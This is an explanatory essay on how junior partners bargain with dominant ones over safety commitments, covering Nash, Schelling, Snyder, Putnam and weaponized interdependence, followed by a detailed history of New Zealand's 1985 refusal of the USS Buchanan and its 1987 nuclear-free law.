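# How governments and AI labs defend safety commitments against a dominant partner

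## How bargaining works between unequal partners

Governments and companies sometimes declare limits on what they will do, allow or supply in order to prevent serious harm. An unequal bargain over a safety commitment arises when a stronger party on which they depend, such as a military ally, customer, supplier or investor, wants a limit changed. Two examples are New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms for using its AI models. The dominant partner is the side that could more easily do without the relationship, and it can therefore do more harm to the other side, the junior partner. Either side may be right about the danger, and sometimes the dominant partner is the one asking for more caution. Economists and political scientists have studied such bargaining since the 1950s, mostly over wages, tariffs and alliances, and a few of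 their ideas explain much of why some commitments survive pressure and others do not.

### Dependence and outside options

A party's outside option is what it gets from its best alternative if the bargaining fails. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) showed how to predict a settlement from the parties' outside options. He considered two parties who can gain by cooperating but must agree on how to share the gain, and he set three conditions for a reasonable settlement. No other available settlement may leave both parties better off. Parties in symmetrical positions must gain equally. And if some possible deals are removed but the agreed deal is still available, the parties must still agree on it. Nash proved that exactly one settlement meets all three conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement.

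Where the parties are dividing money, or anything else that both value in proportion to the amount, each side ends up with the same gain over its outside option. The junior partner's share is then:

junior's share = junior's outside option + ½ × (total − both outside options)

Suppose the partnership is worth 100. If it breaks down, the junior partner can get 10 elsewhere and the dominant partner can get 40. If they split the remaining 50 equally, the junior partner gets 35 and the dominant partner gets 65. The division therefore depends on both partners' outside options.

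| Situation | Junior's outside option | Dominant's outside option | Left to share | Junior gets | Dominant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Junior finds a better alternative | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Dominant finds a substitute supplier | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |

A party's settlement rises by half a point for each point added to its own outside option and falls by half a point for each point added to the other side's. A junior partner can therefore strengthen its position before talks begin, for instance by finding a second customer. Its position can also weaken because of events it had no part in, such as a rival offering the dominant partner the same service. This is why replaceability, meaning how quickly and cheaply the dominant partner can get what the junior provides from someone else, matters so much in these disputes.

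The formula rests on strong assumptions. Nash supposed that the two parties were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences fully. He also considered only cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. Real disputes routinely break that assumption, because a dominant partner can cut aid, raise tariffs or bar a company from government contracts. One can include punishment in the formula by lowering the junior partner's outside option. If a breakdown would also take away the 10 the junior partner has elsewhere, its share falls from 35 to 30. If the dominant partner would also lose 10 by inflicting that loss, the junior partner's share returns to 35, because a threat that hurts both sides equally does not change the division.

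Nash's model also leaves out how the parties conduct the talks. Kibris points out in a survey of bargaining theory that two negotiations with the same possible outcomes and the same disagreement point count as the same problem in the model. Publicity, deadlines, bluffing and the order of moves therefore make no difference in it, though they matter a good deal in practice.

### Commitments that cannot be split

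A safety commitment often cannot be split down the middle the way a sum of money can. A ship carrying nuclear weapons either enters the harbour or stays out, and a supplier either permits a use or forbids it. Nash's bargaining model handles such cases by allowing the parties to agree to a lottery, but it is hard to imagine a government leaving its nuclear policy to chance.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) thought that a deal that would benefit both sides could fail because one side couldn't compensate the other. He contrasted two pairs of neighbours. The first pair would probably split the $1,000 cost of a drainage ditch that each values at $800. In the second pair, each thinks a scout troop is worth eight hours of his week, but running it takes one man ten hours. The troop may never start, even though it is worth sixteen hours to them together, because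 only one of them can do the job and the other has no customary way to compensate him.

Linkage can substitute for a missing payment by making a concession on one issue the condition for a benefit on another. In Schelling's example, two projects each cost 3 and are each worth 2 to A and 4 to B. If the projects are handled separately, B has to pay for both, since neither is worth its cost to A. If B offers to carry out one on condition that A carries out the other, and can convincingly threaten to drop both, A accepts because it would gain 4 at a cost of 3. But a party can also bring an unrelated threat into a negotiation. Schelling gave the example of a government that threatens a purely punitive change in some other tariff during talks on cheese and automobiles. He suggested a narrow agenda as protection, because negotiators who have no authority to discuss anything else are harder to extort.

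When the dominant partner offers no compensation and simply demands a change, the junior partner has a yes-or-no decision. It does better to refuse when the value it puts on the commitment exceeds the punishment multiplied by the probability that the dominant partner will carry it out:

refuse if value of the commitment > punishment × probability of punishment

A junior partner might value a commitment at 20 and stand to lose 50 if punished for refusing to give it up. If it puts the chance of punishment at 0.3, its expected loss from refusing is 15, so it refuses. At 0.6 the expected loss is 30, so it yields. The threshold is 0.4, where the expected loss equals the value of the commitment.

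The probability here is the junior partner's own estimate, which may be badly wrong, and much of the manoeuvring in such disputes is meant to change it. A bigger threat does not always help. Schelling observed that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. If the dominant partner doubles the punishment to 100 and the junior partner's estimate of the probability drops to 0.15, the expected loss is again 15 and the junior partner refuses.

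Disbelief is often reasonable, since punishing a useful partner usually costs the punisher something too. What can make it worth the cost is the precedent effect, the dominant partner's worry that yielding to one partner will encourage others to ask for the same. Schelling gave the advantage to whichever party can point to many other negotiations that a concession would prejudice. A great power with dozens of allies, or a government with thousands of suppliers, can do that easily. A small ally with one protector mostly cannot. (How often dominant partners do carry out their threats is a matter for statistics.)

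The refusal condition also treats the dispute as a single event. A junior partner that expects one concession to bring further demands should count avoiding those demands as part of the value of holding firm. Some leaders hold a commitment as a matter of conscience, and no punishment of ordinary size will make them abandon it.

### What allies fear and what they trade

For a state, the punishment is often the loss of military protection. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described allies as choosing between the fear of abandonment, or being left without protection, and the fear of entrapment, or being drawn into an ally's conflicts. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A state that hosts its ally's bases and backs its policies is harder to abandon but more likely to be drawn into its ally's wars. A junior partner that bans its ally's nuclear weapons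 becomes a less likely target but gives its protector a reason to leave.

Which fear weighs more depends on how much each ally needs the other. Snyder distinguished direct dependence, the need for an ally's help in one's own defence, from indirect dependence, an interest in keeping the ally out of an adversary's hands. In the early 1980s, NATO's European members depended directly on the United States. The United States did not need them for its own defence in the same way, but it had a strategic interest in containing Soviet power, and therefore in what became of them. That interest gives a junior partner more room to bargain than its military weight would suggest. Snyder used the same reasoning to explain French diplomacy before 1914. France bound Russia closer by promising more itself, because it depended on Russia more than Russia depended on it. Britain was the more dependent partner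 in its relationship with France, so France was able to extract a firmer promise from the British.

Snyder also noted that a vague promise gives more leverage over an ally than a firm one, since an ally unsure of support has to behave well to earn it. But a firm promise is better for deterring the enemy, so a dominant partner that stays vague to discipline its ally weakens deterrence. Ambiguity also does not always keep the dominant partner from being drawn into its ally's conflicts. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* recounts how Washington kept its commitments vague so that Taipei could not drag it into a war, and how the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 exposed the limits of that policy.

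The main gap in Snyder's account is domestic politics, which he set aside to keep his theory simple. This omission is serious here because nuclear bans often come from voters and parliaments. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Dilemma*, studied South Korea during three crises between the United States and North Korea. They argue that a weaker ally can feel Snyder's two fears, abandonment and entrapment, at the same time rather than in turn. They predict that such an ally will manage the conflict by coordinating with its protector while promoting peaceful alternatives, seeking international support and offering the adversary inducements to negotiate.

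Entrapment may be rare. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no case in which an American commitment emboldened an ally to court conflict and the United States then fought for it. But that evidence concerns the risk to the United States, so it is of little use in judging the risk to a small country with American weapons on its soil.

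The political scientist James Morrow described alliances as exchanges in a theory he published in 1991 and tested on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. Miyaoka explains the theory in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*. Morrow defines security as a state's ability to preserve the settlements it wants to keep, and autonomy as its freedom to pursue the changes it wants. In an asymmetric alliance, the minor power gains security and the major power gains autonomy. The major power provides protection and in return receives military bases and some control over the minor power's policies.

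Morrow expected alliances between unequal partners to outlast those between equals. A minor power can go on providing bases whether its own army grows or shrinks, so shifts in its strength do not disrupt the exchange of bases for protection. Between equals, any such shift forces them to divide the benefits again. On this account, a nuclear ban withdraws part of what the junior partner provides in return for protection. Its protector therefore has grounds to treat the ban as a change in the terms of the alliance, even if the junior partner regards it as a domestic matter.

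Miyaoka uses the case of Japan to challenge Morrow's assumption that the minor power contributes only autonomy. The United States has expected its allies since 1948 to contribute to defence as well. Japan's military spending rose in every decade from the 1960s except the 2000s, and agreements in 1978, 1997 and 2015 widened the situations in which its forces would work with American ones. If a junior partner could contribute more to defence and give up less autonomy in return, Japan should have regained some. Yet the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and the Japanese government took on more of their cost.

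Miyaoka suggests several reasons: the alliance took on more missions, Washington feared it could not get back any base it gave up, and the bases also protect Japan. Whichever reason matters most, a junior partner cannot assume that being more useful in one area will earn it tolerance in another. *With or without you* (2025) accepts that junior allies trade autonomy for security but adds that they keep trying to reduce their dependence on the power that protects them.

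### Tied hands

So far the junior partner's position has depended on how much each side needs the other. Schelling's best-known argument is that a bargainer can also gain by giving up the freedom to concede. For example, a buyer might value a house at $20,000 but want to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that he won't go higher is not enough, because the seller knows that he would. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays over $16,000, paying more would leave him worse off than not buying. The seller can see this and has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

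Governments do something similar when they negotiate under a law that the executive cannot change. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw the idea used continually during five years of negotiations over foreign aid and military matters, beginning with the Marshall Plan. For safety commitments, the most important version is legal entrenchment, which means writing the commitment into a law, a constitution or a contract so that the current leadership cannot easily trade it away.

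A binding of this kind works only if the other side knows about it and cannot undo it. Schelling saw that contracts are weak in this respect, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A restriction in a company's contract likewise holds only as long as the other signatory is willing to insist on it. A constitutional clause that only a referendum can change is much harder to undo this way.

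Schelling thought that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle than on a number, since a union that insists on $2.07½ an hour will have trouble explaining why it won't accept $2.02¼. By this reasoning, a ban on all nuclear weapons in port is easier to defend than a limit of three visits a year by ships carrying them, but it is also harder to adjust.

Binding oneself to a position risks stalemate. Schelling imagined two parties who bargain by letter, each of whom may sign a binding final offer before receiving the other's. If both do, they reach no deal, although both wanted one. A dominant partner can bind itself just as a junior one can, for example by announcing that it will make no exceptions for allies or suppliers.

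In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) combined this argument with the domestic politics that Snyder had left out. In his account, a national leader negotiates at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, parties, agencies and interest groups whose consent any agreement needs to take effect. Putnam called the range of agreements that the people at home would accept the "win-set". A large win-set makes agreement easier, but the other side can demand more concessions from a leader who is known to have one. A leader with a small win-set can answer that the proposal would never pass at home. Jimmy Carter's administration used this argument in the Panama Canal talks, when the Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

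In the earlier example, with outside options of 10 and 40, any deal that gives the junior partner between 10 and 60 is better for both sides than no deal, and Nash's formula puts the junior partner's share at 35. If its parliament is certain to reject anything below 45, the possible deals run from 45 to 60, so the junior partner gains at least 10 compared with Nash's 35. If parliament insists on 70, no deal is acceptable to both sides, and the junior partner gets only its outside option of 10.

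Putnam's reasoning suggests that a junior partner will find this tactic harder to use than a dominant partner will. He expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States, where people lose little when talks fail, to have smaller win-sets and drive harder bargains. He expected smaller, more dependent countries to contain more people who support international agreements whatever their content. A junior partner's parliament can still limit what its government can concede, but it does so against the interests of constituents who would suffer from a breakdown. The dominant partner may wait for those constituents to object, or may suspect a bluff, since a leader who is unwilling to concede can claim to be unable to. Putnam described his two tables as a metaphor that might lead to a theory.

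### Networks and chokepoints

The theories above deal with what passes between two parties, but some of the strongest pressure runs through networks that everyone uses. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that large networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs carry most of the connections. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. In a wider sense, a chokepoint is any product or service that others need and only one or a few suppliers can provide.

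In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, even those with no presence in the United States, and they mattered because of America's position in the global financial network. European governments, though American allies, protested. In Nash's formula, the sanctions worsened what European firms could expect if they did not go along with the United States, even though trade between Europe and America had not changed.

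Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. A large market alone does not confer this power. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies can together gather information and cut others off, as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off. An ally that shares control of a hub therefore has something close to a veto over its use.

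The 2019 theory mostly assumed that Washington controlled the hubs, an assumption that is now outdated. Farrell and Newman, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, describe a United States that now finds others using the same methods against it. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell cites Secretary of State Marco Rubio's admission that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, and concludes that America needs to adapt to a world where other powers also have chokepoints. China is not a junior partner, but the same logic applies to a small state or a single company that makes something irreplaceable, if it has the legal authority to withhold the product and can bear the loss of sales.

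### What a junior partner can do

The theories point to nine strategies, and a junior partner often combines several of them.

- Open refusal: the junior partner states its limit in public and accepts the consequences. A public stand makes retreat embarrassing, which helps to convince the other side that there will be none. It also gives the dominant partner an audience of other allies or suppliers to worry about, and so a stronger motive to punish.

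- Deliberate ambiguity: the commitment stays on the books while nobody establishes whether all parties are observing it. A government can ban nuclear weapons and refrain from asking what a visiting ship carries. Both sides avoid a confrontation, at the risk that the commitment loses its content. Vagueness about where an ally stands has a cost of its own, since, as Son (2025) notes, doubts about an alliance make outside aggression more likely.

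- Legal entrenchment: a statute, a constitutional clause or a contract takes the decision out of the negotiators' hands. It has to be in place before the pressure comes, and it removes the room for a quiet compromise later.

- Delay: the junior partner neither accepts nor rejects the demand. Kim (2025), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, calls this "demand evasion" when an ally of the United States can avoid answering a repeated demand without provoking punishment. Presumably it works best when the dominant partner has set no deadline and has more urgent business elsewhere.

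- Partial concession: the junior partner gives way on some uses or some cases and keeps the rest. Schelling warned that any concession can make earlier firmness look like a fraud and invite the next demand. The remedy he proposed was a reinterpretation of the original commitment under which the concession is consistent with it. A dominant partner that wants a settlement has a reason to go along with the reinterpretation.

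- Coalition: several junior partners act together, which makes each harder to single out and may give them alternatives to the dominant partner. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* reports that America's core allies are signing treaties and defence procurement deals with one another while they also move closer to Washington. Putnam pointed to another kind of coalition, with groups inside the dominant partner's own country that want the same outcome.

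- Use of a chokepoint: the junior partner withholds, or threatens to withhold, something that the dominant partner cannot soon replace. Each use gives the dominant partner a reason to pay for a substitute, and once it has one, its outside option improves and the junior's share falls, as in the last row of the table above.

- Courts and publicity: the junior partner appeals to judges, legislators or voters whom the dominant partner's leaders do not control. A court that may block a punishment lowers the probability in the refusal condition. Exposure can have a similar effect, because some threats, as Schelling remarked, cannot stand publicity. For a company this route depends on its having legal rights against the government that is pressing it.

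- Exit: the junior partner leaves the relationship or finds another supplier, customer or protector. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, examines what happened when outside powers curtailed arms supplies to Iraq between 1958 and 1982 and to Pakistan between 1947 and 1981. Its argument is that the response depends on whether the client has another source for the weapons and on whether it believes that the supplier is genuinely invested in its security. Depending on the answers, the client gives in, uses the alternative to bargain, endures the shortage or moves its business elsewhere.

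## New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships

In February 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because the New Zealand government could not be certain that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. The United States cut off most military cooperation and, sixteen months later, said it would no longer defend New Zealand. New Zealand kept the ban, made it law in 1987 and still applies it. American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand* (1986) could not recall the United States withdrawing a promise of defense from any other friendly country.

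In the ANZUS treaty of 1951, Australia, New Zealand and the United States promised to consult if one of them was attacked in the Pacific, and to act against the shared threat. The alliance also gave New Zealand joint exercises, access to American weapons and much of the intelligence that Washington shared with Britain. American warships visited once or twice a year, but the visits had little military purpose. In an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' memories, James Morton, a diplomat at the US embassy in Wellington, said the Pentagon had told him the visits were for the sake of the alliance.

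### Neither confirm nor deny

The United States does not say whether a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, it kept nuclear bombs, torpedoes, depth bombs and anti-submarine rockets throughout its fleet, from aircraft carriers to supply ships. Kristensen (2012), in *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant*, dates the policy of "neither confirm nor deny" to the 1950s, when left-wing and anti-nuclear groups in Europe were demonstrating against port visits. Washington later also gave military reasons. According to Morton, the Soviet Union would gain an advantage if it knew that a ship in a certain port had no nuclear weapons, because restocking the ship would take a long time.

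Kristensen thinks the main aim of the US policy of neither confirming nor denying nuclear weapons aboard its ships was always access to foreign ports. An allied government could forbid nuclear weapons on its territory and still receive American warships, as long as it did not try to find out whether they carried any. Japan and Denmark both accepted this ambiguity.

The United States would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and a host that enforced a ban would undermine that secrecy even if it never asked the Americans. If a prime minister admits only ships that he judges to be free of nuclear weapons, anyone can infer that a ship he admits has none and that one he turns away may have some. Britain had the same policy of secrecy for its own navy, and its Foreign Secretary, Geoffrey Howe, explained the difficulty to New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange. According to the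 NZ Herald, Howe wrote that if Lange made a declaration, Britain would have to either comply or "deliberately deceive".

Washington objected to the host country publicly judging whether a ship carried nuclear weapons, so the objection applied as much to an old destroyer with none as to a fully armed cruiser. If New Zealand could make such judgements, voters in Japan or Norway could ask their own governments to do the same.

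The US Navy made no secret of which of its ships had reactors. But it also had what Kristensen calls a "one-fleet" policy, under which it sent no ships to a place that barred some of them. A ban on nuclear-powered ships alone could therefore have ended the visits too.

### The search for an acceptable ship

Lange's Labour Party won the July 1984 election on a manifesto that promised both to keep nuclear weapons out and to stay in ANZUS. Foreign policy probably didn't decide the result. Richard Teare, the deputy head of the American embassy, thought almost any Labour leader would have won, given the inflation, unemployment and emigration at the time.

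George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, was on his way to Wellington for an ANZUS meeting and talked privately with Lange within days of the vote. He left believing Lange had promised to reverse the policy within six months. Lange denied making that promise. Merv Norrish, the only New Zealand official in the room, said twenty years later that Shultz "heard what he wanted to hear", according to The Spinoff's *‘Turd in a punchbowl’* (2024).

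Lange may have invited such misunderstandings. *Friendly Fire* (Hensley, 2013) describes a breakfast at which Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, told Lange that he seemed unconvinced by his own anti-nuclear argument. Lange agreed, and said that the left of his party had made the policy and he could do little about it. Gerald Hensley headed the Prime Minister's Department at the time and disliked the ban. In *Bending over backwards*, a review of the book, the journalist Nicky Hager complained that nearly everyone Hensley interviewed had also opposed the ban.

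Hensley, Norrish and the chief of defence, Ewan Jamieson, worked with Lange on a compromise visit by a ship that could carry nuclear weapons but almost certainly would not. Jamieson flew to Hawaii, where the American fleet commander offered him a choice of three old destroyers. The New Zealanders chose the USS Buchanan. According to Hensley's account in the NZ Herald, the American ambassador then brought Lange a draft request for the visit, and Lange made one minor change.

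Under this plan the US Navy would have disclosed nothing, and Lange could have said he was satisfied with the ship. But the two sides expected different results. Hensley hoped a single visit would settle the matter for three or four years. Jon Glassman, who became the State Department's director for Australia and New Zealand in 1985, remembered it as the start of a gradual return to full access, beginning with the least difficult ships. Hager called the plan a sleight of hand that would have left New Zealand nuclear-free in name only, and Glassman's recollection supports him. Once the government had admitted one ship without being certain it was unarmed with nuclear weapons, it would have struggled to explain why it was refusing the next.

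### The refusal

News of the visit leaked while Lange was in Tokelau, a group of Pacific atolls, where his office could not reach him, so the decision fell to his deputy, Geoffrey Palmer. According to Richard Prebble, a minister at the time, Palmer did not know that the two governments had been discussing the Buchanan for six months.

Officials advised that the ship was "most unlikely" to be nuclear-armed, but it was equipped to fire nuclear anti-submarine rockets and they could not guarantee that it had none aboard. Palmer told The Spinoff that he found the advice "inherently ambiguous" and that approving the visit would have caused "uproar". Jim Anderton, an influential Labour MP, had warned him that he would protest on the wharf with half the party's MPs. The government refused the visit on 4 February 1985.

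Those involved disagree about how the decision was made. Prebble says that Palmer never consulted the cabinet, which would have let the ship in. Glassman recalled that Lange himself refused the ship after a dispute with his MPs. Lange, quoted in NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, explained that "near-uncertainty was not now enough for us", because the public would have seen the ship's arrival as a surrender. He had hoped that the Americans would offer a less ambiguous ship. Kristensen reports that New Zealand asked for one that could not carry nuclear weapons, and that Washington declined because such a visit would not have fully tested New Zealand's willingness to accept ambiguity.

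Few people on either side seem to have believed that the Buchanan carried nuclear weapons. But Lange needed to be able to assure his voters that it did not, and Washington needed to prevent him from giving that assurance.

### The failed search for a formula

The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that within a day of the refusal, an unnamed American official had confirmed that joint exercises had been called off, and the State Department was warning of further decisions. Glassman and a colleague met Lange secretly in Los Angeles and read him the list of sanctions that would follow if he persisted. Lange replied that without intelligence reports he would have more time to read the comics in Parliament. Glassman recalled that a New Zealand official in Washington, who had spent his career on the intelligence exchange, began sobbing when he heard the same list.

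Ronald Reagan approved the policy later that month. Under the White House's *United States Policy Toward the New Zealand Government* (1985), military ties would stay curtailed until New Zealand changed its mind, but "the door remains open to the return of an old ally". The White House then understood New Zealand to be insisting that the United States declare that a ship carried no nuclear weapons. By September Lange had given up any such demand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Zealand to Soften Stance on U.S. Ship Visits*, he sent Palmer to Washington to offer that New Zealand would make its own assessment from its own advice and intelligence, so the Americans would not have to say anything.

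The offer met the wording of the American policy, but New Zealand's judgement about each ship would still have been public. Palmer came home without a deal, and he and Hensley disagree about why. Hensley, relying on officials from both countries, writes in his book that Palmer lectured the Americans on their own constitution. Palmer says that his notes show no such lecture and that the Americans were inflexible because they expected pressure to work. Reagan's directive of the next month, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (1985), supports Palmer's claim that the Americans were inflexible. In it Reagan called the American response "appropriate and effective", kept the cuts in place, and ordered officials to consider further action if New Zealand legislated.

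New Zealand's own position wasn't entirely clear either. After the Buchanan dispute, the slogan in Wellington was "If in doubt, leave it out", and many people took that to exclude any ship capable of carrying nuclear weapons. In December Palmer said that the government would admit such ships if it was confident that they were not carrying any on that visit. Herbert (1985), in *Identification ‘enhanced’*, reported that Lange said nothing had changed, but also claimed that New Zealand had become better at telling whether a ship was carrying nuclear weapons. Lange would not say how, and days later he introduced a bill to put the ban into law.

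Britain tried to help in 1986. Howe worked with the Americans on wording for the bill that both navies could accept, and Britain sent its defence chief and then a junior minister to Wellington. The obstacle was always the clause that had the prime minister decide whether a ship was nuclear-armed. In June Lange told Margaret Thatcher that he was ready to resign if that would help. He also suggested over lunch that New Zealand would never ask the British what their ships carried. Hensley, who thought Lange was only trying to get through a meeting he had dreaded, pointed out that New Zealand was refusing to treat the Americans that way.

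The talks ended in Manila on 27 June 1986. Lange asked Shultz why Washington could accommodate other allies with anti-nuclear policies, and Shultz answered that Denmark, Norway and Spain did not rule out ship visits. New Zealand wanted to accept some ships and reject others. According to Hensley, Shultz then surprised both delegations by adding that visiting ships would inevitably carry nuclear weapons from time to time. The American record of the meeting doesn't contain the remark. If Shultz made it, no wording could have satisfied both sides, because Washington wanted New Zealand to accept nuclear weapons on visiting ships as well as American silence about whether they were aboard. "We part company as friends, but we part company," Shultz told reporters, and within months the United States formally suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand.

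### The 1987 Act

Until June 1987 the ban was a government policy that any later cabinet could have dropped. That month Parliament passed the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987*, which created a nuclear-free zone covering the country's land, internal waters, territorial sea and airspace. Anyone who stations or tests a nuclear explosive device in the zone can go to prison for up to ten years.

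Section 9, the clause at the centre of the dispute, allows the prime minister to let a foreign warship into internal waters only if he is "satisfied that the warships will not be carrying any nuclear explosive device". He must consider all relevant information and advice available to him, including advice on New Zealand's security interests, but the Act does not require him to ask the ship's owner or to be certain. Its definition of a nuclear explosive device also excludes the means of delivering one if the two can be separated. He may therefore admit a destroyer with a launcher for nuclear rockets if he is satisfied that the rockets on board are conventional. The Act would have allowed Lange to admit the Buchanan on the advice Palmer received, if Lange had been willing to say he was satisfied.

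Section 11 gives the prime minister no such discretion. It prohibits any ship that depends wholly or partly on nuclear power.

The Act also exempts innocent passage through the territorial sea, transit through international straits, and ships in distress. It allows a single approval to cover a whole class of military aircraft for a set period, and it mentions aircraft that support research in Antarctica. The United States supplies its Antarctic stations through Christchurch, so this provision meant the two governments did not have to argue over every flight.

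### What the United States withdrew

Washington imposed the measures over about eighteen months. Accounts differ on how complete some of them were. Glassman described a comprehensive end to intelligence sharing, while NZHistory refers only to "visible" intelligence ties.

| Area | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| Exercises | Ended joint exercises in 1985 |
| Intelligence | Cut the flow sharply; New Zealand belongs today to the Five Eyes intelligence group |
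| High-level access | Downgraded political and diplomatic exchanges |
| Military contacts | Required a special waiver for any cooperation |
| Naval facilities | Barred New Zealand warships from American military and coast guard bases |
| Arms and technology | Ended the privileges of a very close ally; still sold spare parts for weapons that New Zealand already owned |
| Security guarantee | Suspended it in 1986 |
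| Diplomatic relations | Kept them |
| Trade | Imposed no sanctions, but promised no more special favours |

The White House did not want to impose economic sanctions or be seen as imposing them, although it noted that New Zealand could no longer expect the preferential treatment of a closer ally. An American official told Reuters in December 1985 that economic cooperation was at stake, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, but the United States never imposed sanctions. Te Ara's *United States and New Zealand*, part of New Zealand's official encyclopedia, records that the United States accounted for a larger share of New Zealand's imports and exports in 1990 than in 1984.

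Washington may have made it easier for New Zealand to refuse by leaving trade out of its response. Shultz and Reagan had stressed from the start that there would be no trade reprisals, so Lange's government knew that the consequences would be mostly military. But American officials worried about what one of them called the "unique ability of New Zealanders to perceive" bullying, and had reason to fear that harsher measures would harden opinion. Since those measures were never tried, it's hard to know whether they would have done more to weaken New Zealand's resolve or to strengthen it.

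### A warning to other allies

The United States had little need of New Zealand's ports. Teare said the visits were unimportant to the navy, and a Defence Department official told Reuters that Washington did not require New Zealand's four-frigate fleet either. "We want to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty," the official said. These remarks suggest that the punishment was meant as a warning to other allies. The best evidence for this is Reagan's secret policy statement of February 1985, which listed four kinds of harm that the refusal had done. Two concerned New Zealand itself: the loss of access and the change in its role within ANZUS. The other two were problems in "other, strategically important areas" and encouragement for the Soviet Union to divide the allies and wait for anti-nuclear groups to succeed elsewhere.

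Officials differed on which countries they had in mind. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* (2012) quotes Kim Beazley, an Australian defence minister of the period, as saying that the Americans were worried about Australia and "particularly worried about the Japanese". Glassman spoke of a lesson for Europe and Japan. Morton, who remembered officials calling the danger "the New Zealand disease", named Norway and Denmark. Japan probably mattered most in the Pacific, since much of the US Seventh Fleet used Japanese ports while Japan's official principles forbade nuclear weapons on its soil. According to Hensley, any comparison of New Zealand's policy with Japan's alarmed the State Department's Japan desk.

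Accounts of Australia's role differ. By Hensley's account, Hawke at first urged Shultz not to retaliate. Glassman recalled that the Australians later pushed "very hard" for action, because the ban might gain support within their own Labor Party. Both may be right, since Hawke gave his advice early on and Glassman was describing the decision to suspend New Zealand. If so, Australia helped persuade the United States to punish New Zealand.

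Washington had motives besides the fear of imitation. Many in Congress thought it unfair that New Zealand wanted protection without sharing the risks. In *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, Cronic cites a speech by the New York congressman Guy Molinari as evidence. American leaders also felt that Lange had misled them. These grievances explain some of the anger, but not why Washington reacted so strongly to losing port visits that its navy barely needed.

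Beazley believed the cut-off was enough to warn Australia and Japan. Kristensen says the strategy failed, because arguments over ship visits triggered an election in Denmark in 1988 and led Sweden's governing party to decide in 1990 to enforce its own ban. Sweden was not an American ally, so its example is weak evidence of whether allies heeded the warning. Neither Australia nor Japan copied New Zealand, though both had other strong reasons to keep their alliances with the United States.

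### Why New Zealand held out

In a 2010 article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, the political scientist Amy Catalinac used New Zealand's case to test four reasons why a small state might oppose its protector. The state might want protection without paying for it, fear being drawn into its ally's wars, seek to restrain the stronger state by non-military means (soft balancing), or want more autonomy in its foreign policy. She interviewed 22 prominent figures in the dispute in 2005 and analysed the parliamentary debates on four private members' bills from 1976 to 1984. Her conclusions, reprinted in Pearls and Irritations' *How and why New Zealand withdrew or was forced from ANZUS*, were that both the interviews and the debates pointed to autonomy. The protest movement had turned the rejection of nuclear ships into a test of whether New Zealand ran its own foreign policy, and the reasons supporters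 gave in the debates closely matched those she heard two decades later.

Because the two sources agree, it is less likely that her interviewees had embellished their memories. Still, the debates took place before the Buchanan affair, and the MPs who promoted those bills weren't necessarily the people who decided in 1985. If Hawke's recollection of Lange is accurate, the prime minister was carrying out a policy he did not much believe in. None of the four hypotheses is a plain moral objection to nuclear weapons, which is the case Lange argued at the Oxford Union, a student debating society, in March 1985. He always maintained that he was anti-nuclear rather than anti-American.

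Public opinion only partly explains the ban. Hensley writes that about three-quarters of those polled wanted to stay in ANZUS and about as many opposed nuclear weapons in New Zealand's harbours. Catalinac found more support for the alliance than for the ban, and only a bare majority behind the government's policy at the time of the dispute. These figures may differ because of the questions asked, since people can dislike nuclear weapons without wanting to lose an ally over them. Either way, the government couldn't tell from the polls which promise to break. American pressure then helped settle the question by rallying voters behind the government. The deputy prime minister of the time told Catalinac that the American reaction had "cemented" the policy further.

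New Zealand's safety made it easier to choose autonomy. The International Churchill Society (2015) notes that instability in Southeast Asia had been the country's only security worry for years, and that the suspension caused little public stir once that worry had gone. Catalinac reached a similar view by comparing New Zealand with Australia. She suggested, on what she called preliminary evidence, that states rediscover their wish for autonomy when they feel less threatened. Low threat and the desire for autonomy are therefore largely compatible explanations, because a country can want an independent foreign policy for decades and act on that wish only when it feels safe enough.

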